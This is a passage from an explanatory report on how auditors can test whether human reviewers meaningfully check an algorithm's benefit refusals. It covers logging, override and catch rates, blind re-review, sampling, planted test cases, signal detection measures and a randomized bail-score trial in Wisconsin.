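| Reasons | What the reviewer wrote, apart from any text that the software filled in | Generated reasons show nothing about the reviewer's thinking |
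| Effect | When the letter went out or the payment changed | The review has to come first |
| Later change | Any appeal or correction, and the reason for it | Some of these cases are errors that the reviewer missed |

Most of these items appear in some form in the framework by Cobbe and colleagues, who recommend recording inputs, outputs, versions, timestamps, how the system presents information to its users, and the steps that put a decision into effect. AESIA also wants the system to record both the action it proposed and the one the person finally took.

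The agency should keep a short log of events rather than film its reviewers' screens. Filming would produce up to 2,400 hours of video a year, much of it showing applicants' private papers, and nobody would watch most of it. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much material can hide what matters and can endanger people's privacy if it leaks. They would keep what is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever has to judge the process, and a short log fits that description far better than video. Because the log also tracks employees closely, the agency should tell them what it records and limit who can read it.

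The AI Act's logging duties won't produce this record by themselves. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Its detailed list of minimum log contents applies only to remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. Similarly, the contents list of CEN-CENELEC's logging draft has a heading for the people involved in review only in the part on biometric systems. A provider of benefits software could probably comply without logging which payslips a reviewer opened. An agency that wants this information should require it in the purchase contract.

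Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for six months, but an applicant's appeal may still be open after that. The agency should therefore keep each record at least until the applicant can no longer challenge the decision.

### Interviews and observation

Records can't show why reviewers acted as they did, and an organisation's own account of its review is weak evidence. The ICO cites a survey of organisations that use AI in which 84% said they checked its outputs and 67% reported significant checking, but the survey can't show what that checking consisted of. An auditor should therefore speak to the reviewers privately, without their managers present.

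An auditor could start with workload. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for quickly accepting the AI's output. If the agency expects 40 files in a seven-hour day, a reviewer has about ten minutes for each, half the time a careful reading takes. The auditor should ask what happens to someone who finishes only 25, and compare the answer with the forms managers use to appraise staff.

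Disagreeing with the software may also carry an unintended penalty. Suppose confirming a refusal takes one click, while granting the application requires a written justification that adds 15 minutes. A reviewer with a target of 40 files a day then falls more than one file behind each time she disagrees. The auditor can ask her to describe the last refusal she overturned and what happened afterwards. If she can't remember one, she may have had no wrong refusals to correct, but if she says her manager was irritated, it is worth following up with her colleagues.

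Reviewers should also be able to explain the system's known weaknesses. The auditor takes these from the provider's instructions and past errors, and asks about them without giving hints. A reviewer who knows that the agency's scanning program can misread £900 as £9,000 has more reason to compare a surprising income with the payslip than one who has only heard that "the system can make mistakes". It also helps to ask reviewers what they consider that the software doesn't. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises guidance under which human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm never received.

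If several people share the task, the auditor should ask each of them separately who is supposed to stop a wrong decision. Gaube and colleagues developed a template for documenting who oversees a system, with what authority and by what process. When they applied it to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them. If a reviewer at the agency thinks the head of the unit checks the refusals before the letters go out, and the head thinks the reviewers have already checked them, both may be relying on a check that doesn't happen.

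Observing reviewers helps the auditor test what they say. An auditor who sits beside a reviewer for a morning can see whether she reads the recommendation first, which documents are slow to load, and whether she keeps a private list of the software's mistakes. People tend to work more carefully when someone is watching, so the auditor should compare these observations with the logs. If the reviewer takes 18 minutes per file under observation and three minutes in an ordinary week, the observed reviews show what she can do but are not typical of her work.

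### Failures that appear before any testing

Some reviews fail the audit because evidence is missing. If the agency has no log of which documents its reviewers opened, the proper finding is that it can't show that the review took place, not that the reviewers opened nothing. This is still serious, since the ICO tells organisations in its draft guidance to record how a person was involved. If logs are missing for every case, that suggests nobody set up the system to keep them. If they are missing only for one reviewer or for the busiest month, the agency should explain why.

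The auditor should interpret copied reasons with more care. Many applicants have incomes above the limit, and a reviewer may reasonably use the same sentence for all of them. A reason that doesn't fit the file should worry the auditor. If the reviewer wrote "the payslips show income above the limit" but the applicant never submitted payslips, it is very hard to believe that she looked at the file. The auditor should check the stated reasons against the original documents for a random sample of cases, and find out whether the software supplied the sentence.

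A sign-off after the decision has taken effect is the clearest failure of the three, because no amount of care by the reviewer can make up for it. If the overnight program treats every recommended refusal as it did in the case from March, everyone who was receiving an advance loses it before a reviewer opens the file. If the agency considers stopping an advance a separate decision from refusing the application, then nobody reviews a decision that is significant for someone with no other income.

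## Judging human review from its records

An auditor with good case records can quickly work out how often reviewers override the software, how long they spend on a file, how much they differ from one another, and how often appeals against their decisions succeed. These figures help the auditor decide where to look, but each can make careless review look good or careful review look bad. Finding out how many of the software's mistakes reviewers correct requires someone to decide a sample of the files again.

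### Override rates

The override rate is the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers change. A low rate, like the agency's 12,000 confirmed refusals, could mean either that the system is excellent or that the reviewers are idle. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that police officers in Spain followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have had good reasons to trust the tool, but the EDPS thinks the figure also raises doubts about whether they were using their own judgement.

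ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* treats an override rate that stays below 5% as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, though it notes that the system may just be very accurate. It suggests comparing the rate with the first months of use, when reviewers were more vigilant. The comparison works only if the software and the cases have stayed much the same. If the provider has since removed half of the errors, the override rate should fall even if reviewers are still as vigilant.

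Managers can also lower the override rate. The EDPS describes Polish employment offices where advisers were formally allowed to change the category an algorithm gave a job seeker, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited doing so. The advisers' low override rate would then reflect their managers' instructions more than their own diligence.

A high override rate is no more reassuring than a low one. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared bail judges in a large American city with the algorithm that advised them, using estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved if released. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, but skilled and unskilled judges overrode it at similar rates and for similar-looking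 defendants, so counting overrides would not have distinguished them.

Override rates also change for reasons that have little to do with errors. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, studied records from 2008 to 2014 on homeless households in St. Louis. Caseworkers placed each household either in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer. The caseworkers had no scoring tool, so the researchers inferred their usual rule from 34 facts about each household and counted departures from it as overrides. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the federal budget year starts. Caseworkers were also less likely to override the rule in favour of a shelter after a week in which more transitional places had come free.

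Pokharel and colleagues point out that households reviewed on Mondays may have had different needs from those reviewed on other days. A rule inferred from past decisions will also mislabel some ordinary decisions as overrides. Still, if an agency's override rate drops in December, the auditor should check the budget and the workload before blaming the reviewers.

A low override rate can have legal consequences. The ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, which predates the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, tells organisations to analyse why and how often reviewers accept or reject the system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. An organisation with a very low override rate therefore needs other evidence that its reviewers genuinely assess the output.

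### Time per case

Review times are most informative when they are very short. A reviewer who confirms a 40-page file in eight seconds can't have read it, but one who takes 20 minutes may have read it closely or may have been interrupted.

Court staff in Los Angeles check debt collectors' requests for default judgment, which lets a creditor win because the defendant hasn't responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates from staffing figures that court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and have to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in that time. The files averaged about 55 pages, and trained law students took 14.1 minutes to check one against written guidelines.

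The attorneys were checking a creditor's request rather than a computer's recommendation, but their work was otherwise much like that of the invented agency's reviewers. The students re-examined 188 cases the court had decided in the creditor's favour and found that 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller award, and 32% had errors the creditor should have had to correct first. The four minutes alone would have proved little, since attorneys who do this every day may well be faster than students, but the short time and the errors together make a shortage of time a very plausible explanation.

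An average review time can also hide a mix of careful and cursory reviews. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager who weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. If reviewers spent 22 minutes on half of their files and two minutes on the rest, they would average a respectable 12 minutes. The auditor should therefore examine the full range of times, separately for confirmed recommendations and overrides.

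### Catch rate and mistaken override rate

The catch rate and the mistaken override rate are much better measures because both depend on whether the software was right. Suppose in a new year the invented agency's software again recommends 12,000 refusals, of which 960 (8%) are wrong. The reviewers override 360 of the 12,000 (3%).

| | Reviewers confirmed the refusal | Reviewers overrode it | Total |
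|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal was wrong | 720 | 240 | 960 |
| Refusal was correct | 10,920 | 120 | 11,040 |
| Total | 11,640 | 360 | 12,000 |

The catch rate (wrong refusals corrected ÷ all wrong refusals) is 240/960, or 25%. The mistaken override rate (correct refusals changed ÷ all correct refusals) is 120/11,040, or about 1.1%. Review has reduced total errors from 960 to 840, but 720 people have still lost an income they were entitled to. If the agency had promised to correct at least 80% of wrong refusals, it would have fallen far short.

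Researchers often call these two mistakes over-reliance and under-reliance, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on a normal rate of acceptance, and lists several tests for excessive reliance. One is whether people accept the system's suggestions more often than the system is right. The agency's reviewers fail this test, because they accept 97% of recommendations from software that is right 92% of the time. Another is whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than correct ones. The reviewers pass this test easily, accepting 75% of the wrong refusals and 98.9% of the correct ones. They find far too few of the errors, but they can evidently tell wrong refusals from correct ones to some extent, since two-thirds of their overrides are right, compared with the 8% they would get by picking files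 at random.

The two rates also help when reviewers differ. Suppose the agency assigns files at random, so each reviewer gets 6,000 recommended refusals, of which 480 are wrong.

| | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Catch rate | Mistaken override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 300 (5%) | 180 | 120 | 37.5% | 2.2% |
| Reviewer B | 60 (1%) | 60 | 0 | 12.5% | 0% |

A and B each leave the agency with 60 fewer errors than the software would have made alone. A manager couldn't tell from their override rates alone whether A was diligent or reckless, or whether B was careful or lazy. A is probably the better reviewer if wrongful refusals matter more than wrongful grants, because she leaves 300 people wrongly refused and B leaves 420. If the agency hadn't assigned files at random, this comparison would be unsafe, because one reviewer might have received harder cases.

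### What successful appeals add

The agency's register shows the 12,000 recommendations and the 360 overrides, but not the 960 errors. Appeals reveal some of those errors. Suppose one in ten refused applicants appeals. Of those 1,164 appeals, suppose 150 succeed because the refusal was wrong when it was made.

The success rate is then about 13%, roughly twice the 6% of confirmed refusals that were wrong, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. An auditor who used the success rate would therefore overestimate how many refusals were wrong. Counting successful appeals would instead give too low a figure, since the 150 successes are only about a fifth of the 720 people whom the agency wrongly refused. Appeals are an even weaker guide to errors where few people contest decisions. In the Los Angeles court, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond.

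The auditor should still examine successful appeals. The ICO's draft guidance on safeguards says that if reviewers regularly change automated decisions when people challenge them, the system may have a problem. If a person had already confirmed the decision, the auditor should also ask why that person missed the error. The auditor should separately count appeals that succeed because the applicant sends new evidence, such as a payslip, since the original reviewer could not have considered it.

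### Recovering the missing figures

An auditor can estimate the 960 errors by blind re-review. An expert decides each file again from the original documents as they stood on the day of the decision, without seeing the software's recommendation or score, the first reviewer's decision or notes, or the letter to the applicant.

The expert should first re-decide all 360 overridden files. If the expert is reliable, this shows that 240 overrides were right and 120 were wrong. Re-deciding all 11,640 confirmed refusals would take too long, so the auditor draws a random sample of 400. If 6.2% of confirmed refusals are wrong, the expert should find about 25 wrong ones in the sample.

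That is 6.25% of the 400, but another sample would have given a slightly different figure. For a share *p* found in *n* files, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Here the margin is about 2.4 percentage points either way, so the true share of wrong refusals is plausibly between about 4% and 9%. Applied to 11,640 confirmed refusals (with the unrounded limits of 3.9% and 8.6%), this gives between 450 and 1,000 wrong refusals that the reviewers missed. The auditor then adds the 240 they caught:

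- with 450 missed errors, the catch rate is 240/690, or about 35%
- with 1,000 missed errors, it is 240/1,240, or about 19%.

The auditor can't say that the catch rate is exactly 25%, but can easily rule out 80%. The estimate of the mistaken override rate is much more precise. It stays at about 1.1% across the whole range because the expert checked every override and the number of correct recommendations hardly changes.

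An expert who gets the overrides in one batch and the confirmed refusals in another can guess what happened to each file. Shuffling the files prevents this, but the software recommended refusal in all 760, so an expert who knows this still isn't blind to its output. The auditor can mix in 240 applications that the software granted, without telling the expert how many there are of each kind. These extra files also give a rough idea of how many grants are wrong. At 20 minutes each, the 1,000 files would take about 333 hours.

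The agency could also make re-review part of its routine. The EDPS describes a parallel version of the "four-eyes principle", in which two people assess the same case without knowing each other's decision. If a second person independently assessed eight randomly chosen refusals a week, the agency would have about 400 such comparisons by the end of the year. It could settle any disagreement before the refusal took effect. The second person would have to be as expert as an outside re-reviewer for the figures to be useful.

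Blind re-review shows how often reviewers missed an error, but not why. A reviewer who confirmed a wrong refusal may have deferred to the software, or may have misread a payslip the same way the software did. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a decision as over-reliance only if the person was right at first and then switched to the system's wrong advice. An agency can't make that distinction from its logs unless it records what its reviewers thought before they saw the recommendation.

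### How many files, and which ones

A smaller sample takes less of the expert's time but gives a less precise estimate. If the expert re-decided only 100 confirmed refusals and found six wrong, the catch rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 43%. With 1,600 files and 100 wrong refusals, the range would narrow to between 22% and 29%, but the expert would need more than 500 hours for those files alone. The auditor should choose the sample size according to the decision that depends on it. Four hundred files are plenty to show that this agency misses an 80% target, but would not settle whether it meets a 30% target.

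Sometimes the expert finds no errors. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an auditor needs about 3/*q* error-free files to support a claim that the error rate is below *q*. If the true rate were *q*, the chance of seeing no errors in that many files would be only about 5%. To claim that fewer than 1% of confirmed refusals are wrong, the auditor therefore needs about 300 error-free files. In the same paper, 140 error-free documents put the error rate below 2.1%, but the paper calls this count generous because the documents came from only 20 sets of source material. Similarly, 300 refusals from one reviewer's quietest week would be poor evidence about the whole year. If errors are that rare, planted cases (test files with a known error) measure the catch rate more efficiently.

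A random sample of all confirmed refusals may also contain too few files from the people who most concern the auditor. The auditor can solve this by stratifying, which means dividing the files into groups and sampling each one separately. To compare reviewers A and B, 200 confirmed refusals from each would be enough. With typical results, A's catch rate would plausibly lie between 25% and 50%, and B's between 8% and 19%, so the auditor could be fairly confident that A's rate is higher.

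An audit also needs to compare how often reviewers depart from the system's advice for different groups of applicants. *Man and machine* (2026) surveys research on judges, including a sentencing study in which age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice. A benefits reviewer might likewise be more lenient with some applicants than others.

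Suppose one in ten of the agency's confirmed refusals concerns an applicant whose documents are not in English. A simple random sample of 400 would include about 40 of these refusals. If six were wrong, the true error rate for the group could be from 7% to 29%. The auditor could instead draw 200 files from this group and 200 from everyone else. If 30 of the first 200 are wrong (15%) and ten of the others (5%), the auditor has found a serious problem that would not be visible in the overall error rate.

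The auditor needs to weight these results before combining them, because the group makes up half of the sample but only a tenth of the refusals. The overall error rate is (0.1 × 15%) + (0.9 × 5%), or 6%. Without weighting, the 40 errors in 400 files would give a rate of 10%.

The auditor should write down the sampling plan before opening the files. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, tells organisations to document the sampling method, the sample size and the errors they will tolerate. It also calls for a process for re-reviewing decisions if a reviewer is found to have made mistakes. At this agency, that could mean reopening thousands of B's refusals.

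### When the experts disagree

Experts make mistakes too, and when errors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can distort the result. If the expert wrongly marks 2% of the 10,920 correct refusals as errors, the error count will rise by about 218 and the estimated catch rate will fall from 25% to about 20%. At least two experts should therefore decide the files independently, with a third deciding those on which they disagree.

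Worledge and colleagues had three law students check each Los Angeles case and used the majority's answer. They also reported how often the students agreed before the vote. For the requirement to prove the balance of the debt, agreement was 92%, which sounds excellent. But most cases met this requirement, so students who guessed "satisfied" most of the time would have agreed often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

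κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was only 0.50 for the balance of the debt, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement. For the debtor's address, kappa was 0.77, with 95% agreement. The auditor should report both percentage agreement and kappa, because two experts who each marked a random 6% of the agency's refusals as wrong would still agree on almost 89% of files.

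Reporting the catch rate with the disputed refusals counted first as right and then as wrong is also more honest than relying only on the third expert's vote. If both experts call 18 of the 400 confirmed refusals wrong and disagree about another 14, the catch rate is about 31% with the disputed refusals counted as right and 20% with them counted as wrong, before allowing for sampling. If the experts keep disagreeing about the same kind of file, the agency's rules are probably unclear, and it would be unfair to blame the reviewers.

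### Decisions with no single right answer

Some decisions require judgement, so two good experts can reach different answers. The agency might have to decide, for instance, whether looking after a sick relative was a "good reason" for an applicant to miss an interview. The EDPS says that where no objective right answer exists, the people checking the system need criteria for a good decision.

For these files, the auditor should ask whether a decision was defensible, meaning that a competent official who read the whole file and applied the rules could have reached it. The expert answers this for both a refusal and a grant, without knowing which the agency chose. A recommended refusal counts as wrong only if no competent official could have refused. If both outcomes were defensible, the auditor leaves the file out of the catch rate and the mistaken override rate.

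This standard can easily become too generous, because a clever expert can find an argument for almost anything. The auditor should therefore decide beforehand what makes a decision indefensible. Sensible grounds would be ignoring a relevant document, applying the wrong rule, or relying on a fact that the file contradicts.

Files where either outcome was defensible are still worth examining as a group. If reviewers approve 40% of these files for applicants under 30 and 20% for applicants over 50, the pattern may be unreasonable even if each decision is reasonable by itself. The auditor still has to say which standard of fairness the pattern violates, because Langer and colleagues note that the definitions of fairness can't all be satisfied at once.

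### Why a minimum override rate is a bad target

A regulator worried about rubber-stamping might require reviewers to override at least 5% of recommendations. This rule is attractive because anyone could check compliance from the register in a few minutes, without hiring experts, and a reviewer who confirmed every recommendation would fail.

Reviewers can comply without reading anything. The agency's reviewers override 360 refusals and would need 600 to comply. If they picked the other 240 at random from the refusals they had confirmed, about 15 of those overrides would be right and 225 would be wrong. The catch rate would rise from 25% to 27%, but the total number of errors would rise from 840 to 1,050, which is more than the 960 the software would have made with no reviewers.

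The target could help if it made people read more carefully. If the extra overrides were as accurate as the existing ones, errors would fall to 760. But reviewers can meet the target whether or not their overrides are correct, so they have a strong reason to choose whichever files are quickest to change. The target also becomes harder to meet honestly as the software improves. If only 2% of recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who found every error would still have to overturn correct decisions to reach 5%.

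Evidence from workplaces also counts against the idea that more overrides mean better decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations most often ended up with worse hires. A maximum override rate would be just as arbitrary, because reviewers who reached it could no longer correct errors.

A regulator can learn more from the override rate if it has independent evidence of how often the software is wrong. Each corrected error requires an override, so the catch rate can't exceed the override rate divided by the software's error rate. With 3% overrides and 8% errors, the agency's catch rate can't be higher than 37.5%, even if every override was right. The regulator can tell without re-reviewing any overrides that the agency has missed its 80% target. If the maximum is above the target, the regulator still has to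 order a blind re-review, because the reviewers may have overridden the wrong files.

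## Testing reviewers with planted cases and controlled comparisons

A blind re-review shows roughly how many errors the reviewers missed, but not whether they would have missed them without the software. Records can't show this either, because each file goes through the agency once, under one set of conditions.

An auditor can test reviewers by giving them wrong recommendations on files where the auditor already knows the right answer. The auditor can also hide the recommendation in some cases, chosen at random, and compare those decisions with the ones reviewers made when they saw it.

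### False threats at airports

Airports have been planting test cases in ordinary work for more than two decades. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to use the software to make screeners more diligent and to record their responses. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If so, she checks the bag again without the added picture.

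The false images measure how well screeners detect threats. They are also meant to keep screeners alert, since most will never see a real bomb. Airports typically add false images to 1% to 4% of bags.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million false images of prohibited items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more false images also caught more real items. An increase of one standard deviation in a screener's score raised the odds of passing a covert test by almost half. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the false images, so a screener's score on false images probably overstates how many real items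 they would catch.

The study also shows how many planted cases it takes to compare individuals. Reliability, in this context, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of luck. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. If a test with reliability *r* becomes *k* times as long, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a new reliability of

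*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With 400 images, reliability would be about 0.9. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

Over the four years, the airport needed more and more images to reach the same reliability, because average scores rose towards the maximum and screeners became harder to tell apart. The screeners may have improved, but they may also have come to recognise the images, since the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year and kept the rest.

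The rising scores are weak evidence that false images improve screening, because the airport data include no group of screeners who worked without them. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) credits the images with increasing attention and motivation, which is plausible. Planted cases are much better supported as a way to measure reviewers' performance than as a way to improve it.

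### Running the test at a benefits agency

The auditor first chooses which errors to plant. Blind re-review and successful appeals show which mistakes the software makes, and the planted cases should include all the common kinds. At the invented agency, the common errors might be a misread income and a stranger's payslip in the file. The errors should vary in difficulty, since a test with only obvious mistakes would overstate how well the reviewers catch errors.

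Next, the auditor builds the files. Each needs a fictional applicant, a full set of documents, an ordinary reference number and the screen reviewers normally see, including the software's score. Two experts should agree, from the documents alone, that the refusal is wrong and that a reviewer could have discovered the error. Otherwise the auditor would blame reviewers for missing something they couldn't have found.

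The auditor then mixes the files into normal work. If the agency spreads 60 planted cases over three months, they will make up about 2% of the 3,060 files its reviewers see. They should arrive on both busy and quiet days, in no regular pattern. Even this small share can distort the result if real errors are very rare. If 1% of the 3,000 real refusals were wrong, the planted cases would triple the number of errors from 30 to 90, and reviewers might become more alert.

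Planted cases must not have any effect outside the test, so AESIA would keep deliberate errors out of live work altogether. Using fictional applicants removes most of the danger, but the audited agency still needs a hidden marker that stops letters and payments and keeps the files out of its statistics and the software's training data. The auditor should test the marker on one file first. Someone must also be available to answer if a reviewer phones the fictional applicant.

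Finally, the auditor tells the reviewers which files were planted, shows them the errors they missed and asks them to explain what they were thinking. Airport screeners get this feedback immediately, which is better for training, but in an audit it is better to wait until the end. A reviewer who learns on the first day that incomes can be wrong by a factor of ten will look for that mistake in the next 59 cases.

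### Reading the results

If the reviewers catch 15 of the 60 planted errors, their measured catch rate is 25%, and the true rate for errors like these plausibly lies between about 16% and 37%. Even the top of that range is far below the agency's target of 80%. The estimate is nearly as precise as the one from the blind re-review, which required an expert to read 1,000 files.

If the reviewers miss none of the 60 planted errors, the rule for error-free samples (3 ÷ 60) suggests that their true miss rate is below 5%. This applies only to the kinds of error tested, so a test using 60 misread incomes doesn't measure whether reviewers would notice a payslip belonging to the wrong person.

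The catch rate also depends on the mix of planted errors. Suppose reviewers caught 12 of 30 misread incomes and three of 30 strangers' payslips, or 25% overall. If misread incomes make up 80% of the software's real errors and strangers' payslips the other 20%, reviewers would catch about 34% of errors in daily work.

Planted errors alone can't show how often reviewers override correct refusals. The airport study had the same gap, because the system recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those did contain a prohibited item, such as an oversized bottle. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. The agency can measure mistaken overrides by having an expert check every override of a real refusal during the test.

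### Whether reviewers can't see errors or won't act on them

A reviewer can let an error through because nothing in the file struck her as wrong, or because something did and she confirmed the decision anyway. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals, helps to separate these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for errors in AI output. Sensitivity is how well someone can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one, given the evidence they perceive.

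Imagine that every file gives the reviewer some feeling of doubt, which is usually stronger when the refusal is wrong. The doubts about correct refusals form one bell curve and the doubts about wrong refusals form another, further to the right. The curves overlap, since some correct refusals look odd and some wrong ones look fine. As Skinner and Giesbrecht explain in *Beyond detection rate* (2025), sensitivity (*d′*) is the distance between the averages of the two curves, and the threshold (*c*) is the point beyond which the person responds. With curves of equal width, both follow from the catch rate and the mistaken override rate:

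*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(mistaken override rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(mistaken override rate)].

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 25% becomes −0.67 and 1.1% becomes −2.29. For the agency's reviewers, with a catch rate of 25% and a mistaken override rate of 1.1%, *d′* is about 1.6 and *c* is about 1.5.

A *d′* of 0 would mean the reviewers couldn't tell wrong refusals from correct ones. At 1.6, a reviewer shown one of each side by side would pick out the wrong one about 87% of the time. A threshold of 0 would lie halfway between the two curves, and 1.5 is very far towards confirming. These reviewers can recognise some wrong refusals but are very reluctant to act on their doubts.

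The table shows what would happen if reviewers became more willing to override refusals but no better at detecting errors. It uses the agency's 960 wrong and 11,040 correct refusals.

| Threshold (*c*) | Catch rate | Mistaken override rate | Wrong refusals missed | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (now) | 25% | 1.1% | 720 | 120 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 5.3% | 480 | About 580 |
| 0 | 80% | 22% | About 190 | About 2,400 |

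The present threshold is defensible because, when only 8% of refusals are wrong, a threshold of about 1.5 gives the fewest total errors. It is too high only if a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful grant. If a wrongful refusal is five times as bad, the middle row is clearly better than the first.

Incentives may explain this reluctance. For example, having to justify each override in writing may discourage reviewers who have only moderate doubts. Removing that requirement wouldn't be enough for the agency to reach its target, however. Catching 80% of wrong refusals while overturning only 1% of correct ones would take a *d′* of about 3.2, twice the present figure. Reviewers would have to become much better at seeing errors, through training, more time or easier access to the original documents. Gaube and colleagues also list training, along with attention and motivation, among the things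 that can stop an overseer from picking up the relevant cues.

The auditor can't tell from the two numbers alone why reviewers are reluctant. A manager might complain about overrides, the reviewers might trust the software too much, or wrong refusals might be rare. But the auditor can repeat the test after the agency changes something. If the agency drops the written justification and *c* falls while *d′* stays the same, the paperwork probably contributed to their reluctance.

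### Withholding a risk score in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested how a risk assessment affected decisions about people who had just been arrested. A judge decided whether to release each person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. The tool they tested, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk of missing court, being arrested again, and being arrested for a violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

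From mid-2017 until the end of 2019, the court made the assessment available in a randomly selected half of hearings and withheld it in the other half. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from this trial. The table uses the counts in the 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Judge did not see the recommendation (943 cases) | Judge saw the recommendation (948 cases) |
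|---|---|---|
| Both favoured a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Software favoured cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Software favoured a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who saw the software's recommendation agreed with it in about 75.5% of cases, while judges who never saw it made the same choice as the software 69.9% of the time. Showing the recommendation increased agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. An auditor with records only from judges who saw it might overestimate the software's influence.

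This extra agreement didn't make the decisions measurably better. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge released someone who was then arrested again, or demanded cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Seeing the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to either kind of mistake. There was also no good evidence that judges overrode the software in the right cases.

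### How the study compares person, machine and both

The second kind of mistake is hard to count because nobody can observe what a person who had to post bail would have done if released without it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can see.

Random assignment solves part of this problem. Suppose judges without the score correctly release 56% of arrestees, meaning they release them and no new arrest follows, while judges with the score correctly release 58%. The two groups of arrestees should contain about the same share of people who would not be rearrested if released. Each of these people gets either a correct release or unnecessary bail, so if correct releases rise by two points, unnecessary bail must fall by two points. The researchers can therefore measure the change in unnecessary bail without knowing how common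 it is.

The software never decided alone in the trial, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every case. If it recommended a signature bond and the judge agreed, they could see the result. If the judge demanded bail instead, they couldn't see what would have happened under a signature bond, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. The range between the two is narrower when the judge and the software usually agree.

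Even so, the range was narrow enough to show that the software alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. The judges made better decisions than the software if unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is arrested again. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. The researchers also tested Llama 3, a now outdated language model, and found it harsher than the judges.

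These figures come from about 40% of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. The summary of the trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), reports similar results. The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations, but 28% of people in the group with the score were arrested again, compared with 27% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Time in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either. *Man and machine* similarly concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions elsewhere.

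Two likely explanations are that the score predicted behaviour poorly and that bail made little difference. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would have behaved differently under a different bail decision. A judge can therefore predict someone's behaviour wrongly without changing what that person does, and the study's measure of a mistake doesn't account for this.

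### Withholding recommendations at the agency

A benefits agency can run a simpler comparison, because experts can establish from the documents whether someone qualifies, whatever the agency decided. Suppose the auditor builds 120 planted cases in which the applicant qualifies but the software recommends refusal. Reviewers see the recommendation in 60 of them, chosen at random, and no recommendation in the others. The agency also has to mix in ordinary cases that the software recommends granting, without showing the recommendation, because reviewers currently receive only recommended refusals and could otherwise infer the recommendation from receiving a file.

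If the reviewers correctly grant 15 of the 60 applications with a recommendation and 39 of the 60 without one, the recommendation lowers their success rate by 40 percentage points, give or take 16. The reviewers know how to decide these cases but defer to the software, so the agency might have them record their own view before they see the software's advice. If they instead get only 17 right without a recommendation, they would probably miss the errors anyway, and hiding the advice wouldn't help much.

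### Objections to testing people in this way

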